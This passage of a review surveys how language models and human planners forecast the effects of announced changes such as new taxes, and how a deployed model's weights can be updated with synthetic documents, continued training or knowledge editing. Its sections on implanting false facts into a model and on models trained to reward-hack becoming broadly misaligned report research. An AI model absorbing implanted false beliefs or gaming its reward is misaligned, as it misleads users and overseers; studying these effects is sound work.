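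In more than a third of cases, true information did not improve GPT-4o's forecast. If the 114 cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. On that assumption, GPT-4o did better than the 50% expected from random revisions, but the top three systems' scores in the first column are too close to rank. The average gain was also modest. GPT-4o's mean squared error fell by 14.9%, which means its typical error shrank by about 8%.

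All three language models, when used alone, did worst on intensity out of the four tests. This is a serious weakness for announced changes, because a model that gets the direction right may still predict much the same effect for a 10-cent tax as for a 50-cent one. Combining GPT-4o with a numerical forecaster slightly improved its intensity score but lowered its restraint score from 85% to 72%, so it reacted more often to irrelevant news.

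The intensity test checks only the order of the revisions. To assess their size, Jang and colleagues found real cases with similar histories in which the same kind of event had occurred, and measured how far the outcomes departed from the model's neutral forecasts. In predicting these departures, GPT-4o's revisions had 11% lower squared error than no revision. The error was about 18% lower than no revision for DoubleCast and MoiraiAgent, and 5% higher for Mistral 7B. Some of the departures were noise that no model could have predicted, but the results give little reason to trust the size of a revision.

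The three language models are old; GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024. One probable reason for using them is that the benchmark needs outcomes from after a model's knowledge cutoff, and there are few of these for recent models.

Most of the scenarios never happened, so there is no outcome to compare the forecasts with. In *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate model to score how well a forecast fits a text. Their forecaster, TADiff, is a diffusion model, which produces a series by gradually removing noise. It first tries to strip the effects of past conditions from the history, then builds a forecast from what remains and a description of future conditions, such as a football final that will affect traffic.

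On artificial data, where Gu and colleagues could calculate the alternative outcomes, TADiff's average absolute error was 0.54, against 0.55 for the next-best method. On four real datasets, its forecasts scored best for fitting the text of imagined futures, but the researchers had fine-tuned it to raise those scores. On the traffic data, this fine-tuning raised the text-fit score under true conditions from 80.8 to 81.4 but made the forecasts less accurate, with the average error rising from 0.31 to 0.35.

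### Newer models and stated effects

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 10,000 stretches of data that numerical models had forecast poorly. Each model receives a structured description of the future values, including their range and the start, end, direction and size of local changes. An AI system derived these descriptions from the actual outcomes, so the test measures whether a model can turn a known effect into numbers, not whether it can work out the effect itself. Errors are scaled so that 1 equals the error from repeating the last seasonal pattern.

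| Method | History only | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.78 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| MoiraiAgent with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Claude Opus 4.8 with a description of the future only matched TimesFM-3 without one, partly because it often produced the wrong number of values in long forecasts. Only 2% of its medium-length forecasts had the right number, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Liu and colleagues had to cut or pad the rest.

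The descriptions helped most with location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level. For series with a location shift, descriptions of the local changes cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by two-thirds, from 0.89 to 0.29. They cut it by 31% for series with temporary departures and by 6% for series with changes in seasonal pattern.

Even when the size of a change was stated, the models did not always copy it accurately. On a scale where the range of past values is 100, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced every stated size to within 5 points in 82% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 41%. MoiraiAgent, which used code to edit a numerical forecast, did so in 93%. This suggests having a person or a language model estimate the announced shift and using code to apply it to the numerical forecast from the effective date. But code can make the result too smooth. In two examples, MoiraiAgent replaced normal fluctuations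 with flat stretches or straight lines, even though its average error fell.

### When the system must find the announcement

In all these tests, the model receives the relevant text. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead requires an agent to find it among 10,342 documents. For each of 279 forecasting tasks, it spreads the evidence over several documents and adds misleading ones. Some of the misleading documents describe a similar event in a different place or period, and others contradict the recorded history.

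Giving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the correct evidence roughly halved its error on a subset of tasks, which is the most that a perfect search could achieve with that model. The gain was smaller on the full set. There, the original text cut Gemini's error by 26%, from 0.341 to 0.253. It cut MoiraiAgent's error by 36%, from 0.357 to 0.228, when MoiraiAgent ran on Gemini.

The agents fell far short of this ceiling. OpenAI's Codex found 28% of the evidence, and the other four each found 3% to 4%. With Codex's findings, Gemini's error was 0.336 and MoiraiAgent's was 0.322, so only MoiraiAgent improved much. With any other agent's findings, both forecasters did worse than with no text. Giving Gemini the complete relevant documents also made it worse, so Gemini needed the evidence extracted first. Removing misleading material from Codex's findings recovered about half of the possible gain in the subset.

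Tang and colleagues separated evidence about the past from evidence about the future in 80 tasks written by domain experts. Evidence about the past explains patterns in the history, such as an anomaly that the forecaster should ignore, while evidence about the future covers conditions known in advance, such as scheduled maintenance and announced policy changes. Codex found 26% of the evidence about the past but only 16% of the evidence about the future. An agent that sees a dip in the data may look for its cause, but past sales contain no sign of a tax that starts next month. A deployed system should therefore search separately for announcements about the forecast period, for example in a law gazette or a company's price notices.

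Even when agents found the right documents, their summaries sometimes dropped numbers and qualifying words. Dropping the word "proposed" from a summary of a pending bill could make a possible change sound certain. The documents are artificial and include none of the conflicting sources found on the open web, so Tang and colleagues expect real systems to do worse.

### Hindsight in the text

Many of these benchmarks use text written after the event, which can include information that nobody had beforehand. Suppose a new tax cuts sales from 100 to 80. Before the tax starts, a forecaster has only the announcement that "a tax of 50 cents a litre applies from January". Somebody who has seen the later sales figures might write that "the tax will cause a marked and lasting fall in sales". That sentence reveals the direction of the effect, its duration and roughly its size, even though it contains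 no sales figures.

In *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of more than 7 million scenario descriptions for time series. They showed a language model the past and future of each series and asked it for a scenario that would help to predict the future. For the test set, they had GPT-5.2 forecast each series with and without the text and kept 904 cases in which the text helped. Showing the model the future can leak the outcome into the text, and keeping only the cases in which the text helped excludes those in which it made the forecast worse.

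Zheng and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the dataset as a way to test whether models can use text about the future at all, and warn against treating the results as the gains to expect in practice. Their own results suggest that those gains may be much smaller. DoubleCast, which they trained on this dataset, had a 17% lower error than the numerical model Chronos on the selected test set. On two real datasets with text from other researchers, its error was only 1% to 5% lower. On a third, which required longer forecasts than it had trained on, it did worse than Chronos. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the real texts may also have been less relevant to the outcomes.

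DoubleCast also has trouble with dates. When a text places a disruption in the first two days, the model may start the effect too early or spread it over too many days. This is another reason to let code apply a change's effective date.

The other benchmarks contain different amounts of hindsight. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, the descriptions are deliberately based on the outcome. In *Context is Key*, the researchers sometimes changed the outcome to fit the text. *What If TSF* limits hindsight more, because the process that extracted events from sources and wrote the true scenarios did not use the later values of the series. But the sources covered the forecast period, so a scenario could include events that nobody had foreseen. Jang and colleagues also chose starting points where three numerical models had all missed in the same direction, which made it easier for text to improve the forecast. GPT-4o's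 65.5% is therefore probably higher than it would be with real announcements and ordinary cases.

### What a fair test requires

*LEAF* comes closer to real use because it accepts only events published before the forecast date. A search agent gathers the events, and two fact-checking agents must agree that each is authentic and correctly dated, although one of them runs on the same model as the search agent. When 47 specialists checked 500 cases, they found that later information had leaked into 8.6% without fact-checking and 1.6% with it. The publication date was right in 61% of cases without fact-checking and 81% with it, so many dates were still wrong, but few of these errors let in later information.

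A model's training data can also include the outcome of an announced change. Tan and colleagues found that models' performance on tests of share price trends was on average 147% higher for periods before their training cutoffs than for later periods. An old announcement is therefore a poor test for a new model, even if every document in the context has the right date.

With both kinds of leakage reduced, news still helped, though unevenly. Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted the direction of weather measurements three days ahead 69% of the time with news and 46% without it. For electricity, the figures were 65% and 51%. Guessing among the three options would give 33%. News made no useful difference for the next day's share prices of large companies (39% with news and 40% without). Repeating the last price beat every model at forecasting exact share prices.

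In forecasts of hourly weather over three days, news reduced Claude Opus 5's error from 0.81 to 0.64, compared with 0.69 for Chronos-2, a numerical model. Most of the other language models did no better than numerical models even with the news. Weather reports often contain professional forecasts, so some of the gain may come from copying them, and a change such as a new tax may have no comparable forecast to copy.

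Other benchmarks support this caution. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced TimesX, a benchmark of real time series designed to limit leakage. Many methods that had done well on older benchmarks failed on it, while simple combinations of forecasts that used the text did well. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, 2026) found that context improved the forecasts of all four text-reading models tested for this, but that wrong or mistimed context made forecasts worse. Numerical models still ranked highest overall.

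A later study, *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026), combines the two safeguards. It uses a refreshed version of TimesX that contains only text available on the forecast date. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose cutoff the study gives as August 2025, it uses only forecasts that start after September 2025.

A test of announced changes could follow the same rules and add some of its own:

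1. Researchers choose the changes from a list of announcements before looking at their effects. They keep changes that turned out to have little effect and those that a government later postponed or cancelled.
2. The model receives the original announcement, with its date, and nothing published later.
3. The outcomes come from after the model's release, because training data can extend past the stated cutoff.
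4. The same model forecasts without the announcement, with it, with only the date and planned value as numbers, and with an unrelated announcement. These comparisons separate the value of the words from that of the numbers and reveal whether the model reacts to any text at all.
5. The researchers score the periods before and after the effective date separately, since people may stock up beforehand. They also score the range of each forecast as well as its centre.

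*LEAF* and the study with the refreshed TimesX meet only some of these conditions. Both limit the text to what was available on the forecast date and use outcomes from after a model's training cutoff, though not necessarily from after its release. Neither is limited to announced changes, so their results do not show how well a model can forecast the effect of a new law from its announcement. In the cleanest test, researchers would publish the models' forecasts before a change took effect, when neither the training data nor a search could contain the outcome. The results would take months, and each change would provide only one case, so the researchers would need to follow many changes in different countries at once.

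## How well people adjust forecasts for special events

Companies were adjusting forecasts for upcoming events long before language models could process announcements. Typically, software produces a baseline forecast from past sales, and an employee then raises or lowers it to account for information the software lacks, such as a promotion planned for next month. Researchers call this judgmental adjustment. Many companies store both forecasts, so researchers can check whether the adjustment helped.

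### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for such adjustments in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula has no term for them, but the observer can see the injury and hardly needs data to know that it will keep him home.

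Meehl nevertheless warned against overriding formulas often, because people find too many exceptions. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction reverses it, so overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases people pick. If a formula is right 80% of the time, they have to pick cases in which it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared people with formulas in predicting health or behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the person in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the people had all the information the formula used, plus more. In one study, college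 counsellors who had interviewed new students and read their files predicted the women's grades only about as well as an equation with two variables, and the men's grades less well.

Extra information therefore does not by itself make a person more accurate than a formula. But these studies compare people and formulas over whole sets of cases. They don't test the approach that Meehl's example supports, which is to follow the formula unless there is an obvious reason not to.

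Like the broken leg, an announced change is a known fact that the formula's data does not contain. But unlike a tax rise, a broken leg also settles the outcome. The example therefore justifies moving away from the neutral forecast but doesn't show how far to move.

### Adjustments in four companies

The best-known field data comes from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer in Britain. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) analysed 66,068 of the companies' forecasts, each for one month or one week ahead. The three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The table gives errors as a percentage of actual sales.

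| Company and direction | Adjusted forecasts | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1 | 64.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

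Downward adjustments reduced the error on every measure. The manufacturers' upward adjustments raised the average error but lowered the median, partly because errors were measured as percentages of actual sales. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a few greatly exaggerated increases can outweigh many modest improvements.

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that the retailer's staff often entered a level of stock that demand would seldom exceed, instead of the most likely demand. Many of their figures were therefore too high on purpose, which helps explain why the retailer's upward adjustments look so inaccurate. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasting the most likely demand first and then allowing for the costs of ordering too much or too little.

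The manufacturers' planners also made adjustments in the wrong direction, including about 34% of their upward adjustments and 28% of their downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Bad timing does not seem to be the reason. If sales had risen a month later than planners expected, the next adjustment should usually have been right, but a third of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were wrong too.

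In the published version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. This may be because larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. In the 2006 figures, the larger half of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half only 55%, little better than chance. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners make a large change only when they have a good reason, since they may have to answer for it, and that many small changes merely show that somebody has looked at the forecast. This is plausible, but the companies kept no usable records of planners' reasons, so the data can't show how many of the large changes were responses to a particular event.

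Overall, adjustment lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. A ban on upward adjustments would have increased this gain to about 9 points, but it would also have prevented the improvement in the median error. Fildes and Goodwin write that the ban would have increased the gain to more than 20 points, which is misleading because they average over only the forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 points are an average over all the adjusted forecasts.

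The advice to distrust upward adjustments may not apply outside sales. Sales planners hope for high numbers, but a hospital manager who forecasts admissions after a policy change probably does not. The closest evidence on policy changes comes from economic forecasting. Fildes and colleagues cite several studies from the early 1990s which found that experts improved statistical models' forecasts by allowing for special events that the models left out.

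### Promotions at one manufacturer

The four-company data mixes adjustments for events with adjustments for other reasons. Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) separated them in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*. They analysed 18,096 weekly forecasts for a manufacturer of household products, 1,515 of them for weeks with a promotion. They expressed each error as a multiple of the standard deviation of that product's sales.

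In promotion weeks, the average error was 1.15 before the planners adjusted the software's forecasts and 1.34 afterward. The planners were right to expect higher sales, since the software's forecasts were typically 30% too low, but the adjusted forecasts were typically 16% too high.

Whether an increase improved the forecast depended on its size. Most increases were no larger than about three standard deviations, and these reduced the error. A few were larger, some close to ten standard deviations, and they added more error overall than the smaller ones removed. Planners presumably made the larger increases when they felt most certain of a strong effect, so their confidence was a poor guide to how large the effect would be.

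This result can be consistent with the finding that larger adjustments help more, because a group of "larger" adjustments may contain many moderate ones that help and a few extreme ones that do harm. As with location shifts, an adjustment in the right direction does harm only if it is more than twice the right size, so a planner who is unsure of the size takes less risk with a moderate adjustment.

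Trapero and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the planners. They added an event indicator for promotions to the forecasting method and allowed its effect to spread over several weeks. On the promotion weeks in their test, the average error was 0.96 for the original software, 1.12 for the planners and 0.89 for the new model. A formula that combined the planners' forecasts with the new model's did better than either, so the planners still had information that the model lacked.

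The gain from combining them is uncertain. The formula gave the planners a different weight when their increase was below 2.5 standard deviations, and the researchers seem to have chosen that threshold from a chart that included the test data. Planners might also adjust differently once they knew a formula would correct them.

Like other event indicators, this one can't estimate an effect before a product's first promotion. First promotions are the cases most like a new tax, and the planners' judgement may be more useful for them, but Trapero and colleagues do not report their results separately.

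### How people use information about promotions

Company records show what planners changed but rarely what they were thinking about. For *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran experiments in which they controlled the information. In the first, 112 management students each forecast the effect of a promotion on 12 products. The researchers told them that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. For each product, the students also saw 24 periods of past sales that included one earlier promotion, a forecast that did not account for the coming promotion, and up to four statements about the coming promotion, for example that the company was spending double the usual amount.

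The researchers had generated the sales figures independently of the statements, so the best answer was always close to 50%. The students' median answer was 30%, and only a quarter of their answers were above 50%.

One distraction was the earlier promotion. If a product's promotions all have the same underlying effect, the best estimate combines the general average with the last result:

estimate = (1 − w) × average effect + w × last observed effect, where w = V/(V + σ²).

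V is the variance of the true effects across products, and σ² is the variance of the random noise in sales. In the experiment, the true effects were spread evenly between 80 and 120 units, so V is about 133. The last result should therefore get a weight of 8% in the series where the noise had a standard deviation of 40 units, and 2% where it was 80. If each promotion's effect is independent of the previous one's, the last result should get no weight.

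The students gave it far more weight, about 28% in a regression on their answers. In a second experiment with 30 executives, those who saw an earlier promotion but no statements gave it about 68%. These regressions use logarithms, so the comparison with 8% is rough, but that does not explain such a large gap.

The statements also affected the students' forecasts, which were about 10% lower when all four statements were discouraging than when all four were encouraging. The experiment shows that people change a forecast in response to a plausible reason even when they have no evidence of how much that reason matters. It doesn't show that such statements are always worthless, because they were irrelevant by design.

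The students underestimated promotions, whereas the planners in Trapero and colleagues' data overestimated them. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal think the students tended to choose a number between the software's forecast and the result of the last promotion, which would pull their answers down. Company planners also see the software's forecast, but they may want the promotion to succeed. Offering some students a voucher if the uplift exceeded 50% did not make them more optimistic, though a voucher is a weaker incentive than pressure from a sales department. The executives' answers were also closer to the correct value, with a mean of 49% and a median of 40%. A company therefore can't apply a correction factor from another setting without checking it against its own records.

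The researchers acknowledge that the students may also have made errors because entering 50% for every product seemed too easy, or like a sign of not taking part properly. Planners in companies are similarly tempted to change a forecast to show that they are doing their job.

### Adding the event to the model

A planner can add an event indicator to the model instead of changing the final forecast. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied planners at a British retailer who did both. Adding an indicator is easier than guessing the event's effect, and a planner can add the same indicator for many products at once.

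The planners could identify events that mattered, but they added variables inconsistently and too often, so the method worked less well than Sroginis had expected. Each unnecessary variable makes a model more likely to fit noise rather than a real effect. Operators could reduce this problem by having software test each variable on past data before the model uses it, but this test can't help with a first-time change.

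### Aids for better adjustments

Decomposition divides one difficult estimate into several easier ones. For a sugar tax, a forecaster could estimate separately how much of the tax retailers will pass on to buyers, how buyers will respond to higher prices, and how much they will stock up beforehand. In a laboratory experiment on promotions, Sroginis gave participants software that helped them break down written information in this way. Their forecasts improved, and they made fewer and smaller adjustments in every version of the experiment.

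To use structured analogies, a forecaster lists similar past events, judges how similar each one is and derives the forecast from their outcomes. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal cite a 2007 laboratory study by Lee and colleagues in which software made forecasts more accurate by finding similar past promotions and showing their average effect. Promotions have many close precedents, but a country's first sugar tax may have only a handful, all from other countries, so the forecast would depend much more on the forecaster's judgement of similarity.

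Displaying the average effect of similar events may not be enough either, since the participants in Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal's own experiments knew the average and still departed from it. A system could instead add that average to the forecast itself and ask for a reason before anybody changes it. The researchers did not test this, but it would make following the average the easiest choice.

Analogies require a record of past events and their effects. Fildes and Goodwin describe a survey of forecasters in which 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every adjustment and reviewing large errors afterwards. Feedback alone may have little effect. Fildes and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though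 the screen showed that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

A company could also forbid small adjustments, since these had a poor record in the four companies. But planners there were free to adjust by any amount, and under a limit they might make their small changes larger, so this evidence is weaker than a trial of the limit itself. A limit could also do harm when an announced change has only a small effect. Requiring planners to name an event for each adjustment would address the cause more directly, because many small changes have no particular event behind them.

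### People compared with language models

Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023), in *Human vs Large Language Models*, gave retail forecasting tasks to 123 people and five language models. Some of the products were on promotion, and the participants received either a simple statistical forecast or one that already allowed for promotions. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, while ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 were less accurate. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions, and the forecast that allowed for promotions did not consistently help either group.

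These models are now more than three years old, so the study provides little evidence of how people compare with current ones. Its design is more useful than its results, because people and models received the same task and researchers could repeat it with newer models.

Language models have since become much better at a different kind of forecasting, answering questions about future events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on ForecastBench, which tests this skill. Such a system could help estimate whether a bill will pass, but a good score on ForecastBench doesn't show that it can estimate how far a tax will reduce sales, which is a separate skill.

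Some recent systems give language models the kind of structure that researchers recommend for people. In *JudgeCast* (2026), the model first labels the expected effect of each covariate as strongly negative, negative, neutral, positive or strongly positive. It then chooses a numerical adjustment based on all the labels together, using earlier adjustments as a reference. This is a form of decomposition, and the labels let a person see whether a bad forecast came from an adjustment in the wrong direction or of the wrong size. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) limits an agent to a fixed set of changes and requires evidence for each one. The paper presents this as a response to the bias, overreaction and undocumented changes found in studies of human planners.

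Researchers could test whether models are as easily distracted as people by giving them the students' task, which includes a known average effect and irrelevant statements. Jang and colleagues' restraint test also used irrelevant information, but it provided no known average effect, so it could not test for the students' main mistake, which was departing from that average.

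## Updating a deployed model before the change takes effect

A developer can also change a model's weights so that it learns the new rule. The main difficulty is timing. In one test question from Prior and colleagues, police stop a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017, and an officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time, but since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order such samples themselves for certain traffic offences.

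If a developer had replaced the old rule with the new one in a model's weights in July 2017, the model's answer that officers needed no judge would have come a month too early. An update in October would have left the model giving outdated answers for weeks. Even an update on 24 August would have caused errors, because nearly all open cases on that day concerned earlier samples. A court hearing an appeal in 2019 might still have needed the old rule.

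The model therefore has to learn a dated rule, such as "a judge's order is needed before 24 August 2017, but not from then on". A developer can add a dated rule before the change takes effect without making current answers wrong, provided that the model applies the date, which it may not do. In the tests on Chinese judgments, models could mostly state the rules on which law applies but still cited the wrong law.

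Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't edit a model's weights, so they have to wait for a new model, which may not be released in time for a change in the law. The methods below are mainly for developers and for operators of open models.

### Continued training on new text

The simplest update is to resume the original training with newer documents. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models, using educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then asked the models questions drawn from daily news. The table gives the percentage of true-or-false questions on which a model's answer changed.

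| Model | Before cutoff: became right | Before cutoff: became wrong | After cutoff: became right | After cutoff: became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

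Most models gained more than they lost, and their average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original. But the answers to about one in ten older questions went from right to wrong, which an operator who looked only at average accuracy would miss. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses that changed, since a model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time. Guessing succeeds less often on multiple-choice questions, and on those about the period before the cutoff, the losses ranged from 1.6% to 11.7%.

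It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning new facts. Öncel and colleagues wrote extra questions from pages published after the training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028 on a score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main questions about events after the cutoff. They treat this as evidence that the models had not merely memorised pages. But no training page could have reported those later events, so part of the improvement probably reflects a better sense of recent news in general, whereas handling an announced change requires knowing the specific rule and date.

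*TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark that gives a model web crawls one at a time, found that models trained only on new crawls forgot much of the older ones, and that mixing in old data was essential to prevent this. Öncel and colleagues did not deliberately add old data, but 60% to 70% of the web addresses in their crawls had appeared in earlier crawls, which had a similar effect.

Old text replayed in training also repeats the old rule. In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) trained language models on European court judgments in order of date. In a case study, they found that replaying past judgments could reinforce precedents that later ones should have replaced. A developer could date every document, or add a note to those describing a replaced rule, so that the model has some basis for telling the old rule from the new one.

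Later training can also undo part of an update. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then apply preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones. In experiments by Öncel and colleagues, the new knowledge survived fine-tuning, but preference training removed part of the gain in Llama-3.1-8B and increased it in OLMo2-7B. Developers should therefore test the finished model and leave enough time to retry the update before the change takes effect.

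### Training on documents about the change

Before a rule takes effect, few documents describe it. Synthetic document fine-tuning fills this gap with generated text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model turn this description into varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then revise them.
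3. Put a marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Train on 40,000 documents of each kind. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on documents that stated them. They then tested whether each fact affected related answers. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually gave answers that fitted the implanted fact. They also kept to it when told they had been trained on something false, and through four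 rounds of argument with another model. Facts that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were much less stable.

Stating the fact in a prompt also affected related answers, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that directly edits particular weights, did badly on both kinds of test.

A plausible reform should be easier to implant in a model than a new law of gravity. However, the results for events after the training cutoff are less impressive than they look, because the model already favoured many of the false versions before it was trained on them. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a false version in which the event never happened seemed more likely.

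*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teaching models new facts about the future. The researchers invented elections, disasters and sports events for 2030 to 2035 and trained models on news articles about them. A second training stage rewarded correct answers over outdated answers, made-up answers and needless refusals. The method scored about 14 percentage points higher than earlier ones on questions about these events and their consequences. It worked best when the model also received ten retrieved facts, so an operator can combine training with retrieval. Most of the facts had no well-known older version to displace, which makes the task easier than replacing a familiar legal rule.

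Replacing what a model has already learned may be harder than its answers to direct questions suggest. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when later training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned. The documents were meant to break this link between reward hacking and broader misalignment. The study concerns behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about legal rules, but it is a reason to test an updated model on whole cases as well as on questions about the new rule.

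Implanted facts tend to persist, which is a disadvantage if a parliament postpones the change. Some models in the study by Slocum and colleagues argued back and cited supporting details from their training documents, and a model might do the same when a user reports the postponement. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training that would make an update easier to reverse, because the model learns to treat a fact as true when its prompt states it. A developer could train the model in November and, starting on 1 January, have software add the statement only to questions about events after that date. The training used 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for ordinary synthetic training. Under repeated challenge, models abandoned the resulting answers more easily than those from ordinary synthetic training, but less easily than answers based on a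 prompt alone.

Deployed systems need many updates in succession. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. Training on varied examples did more than repetition to help the models use a fact in new questions. Whether a fact lasted depended on how the later facts were trained. An operator who adds a rule in March therefore has to repeat the tests for the rule added in January.

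### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing tries to avoid general retraining by changing only the weights that produce a particular fact. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a memory. It receives a list of numbers k, the key, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle, and returns another list, the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

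W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The terms are as follows:

- k\* is the key for the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with its name.
- v\* is the value that makes the model answer "Paris". An optimiser searches for it while limiting changes to the model's description of what the Space Needle is.
- C describes how keys usually vary together. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text.
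- v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix returns now.

Multiplying W_new by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the edit produces exactly the intended value for this key. For any other key k, the output moves by the same difference multiplied by

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that is unrelated in the sense defined by C. The change has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row.

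ROME is poorly suited to dated rules, probably because the key in its formula depends mainly on the subject's name. Questions about section 574b in December 2024 and in February 2025 would have nearly the same key, so both would receive the new value. ROME replaces the old association, and its formula has no term for the date when the new one takes effect.

In early work, Meng and colleagues reported 99.8% success on edited statements in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. But Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that common tests of editing fed the model the correct words of the answer while it was answering and cut its output at the correct length. In ordinary question answering, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. ROME corrected 58.5%. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate of the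 methods tested fell to about 10%.

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested ways of updating a model with more than 500,000 real changes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. ROME and the related method MEMIT ruined the model within the first few hundred changes. Ordinary training of LoRA adapters did better, especially when the researchers averaged old and new adapters after each batch. The model did best with retrieval, answering 79% of reworded questions correctly, but it did poorly on questions that combined two changed facts because the search found both in only 10% of cases.

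Those studies tested methods from 2024 or earlier on models that are now old. Evidence from 2026 is still unfavourable, though it also comes from small models. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) used RippleEdits, which tests whether an edit carries over to its logical consequences without damaging other facts about the same subject. With Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval scored 0.44 out of 1, ROME 0.15 and AlphaEdit 0.17. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact turned correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away in a network of related facts, and that this long-range damage persisted more in larger models. Checking only closely related facts will therefore miss some of the damage.

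### Separate weights for separate periods

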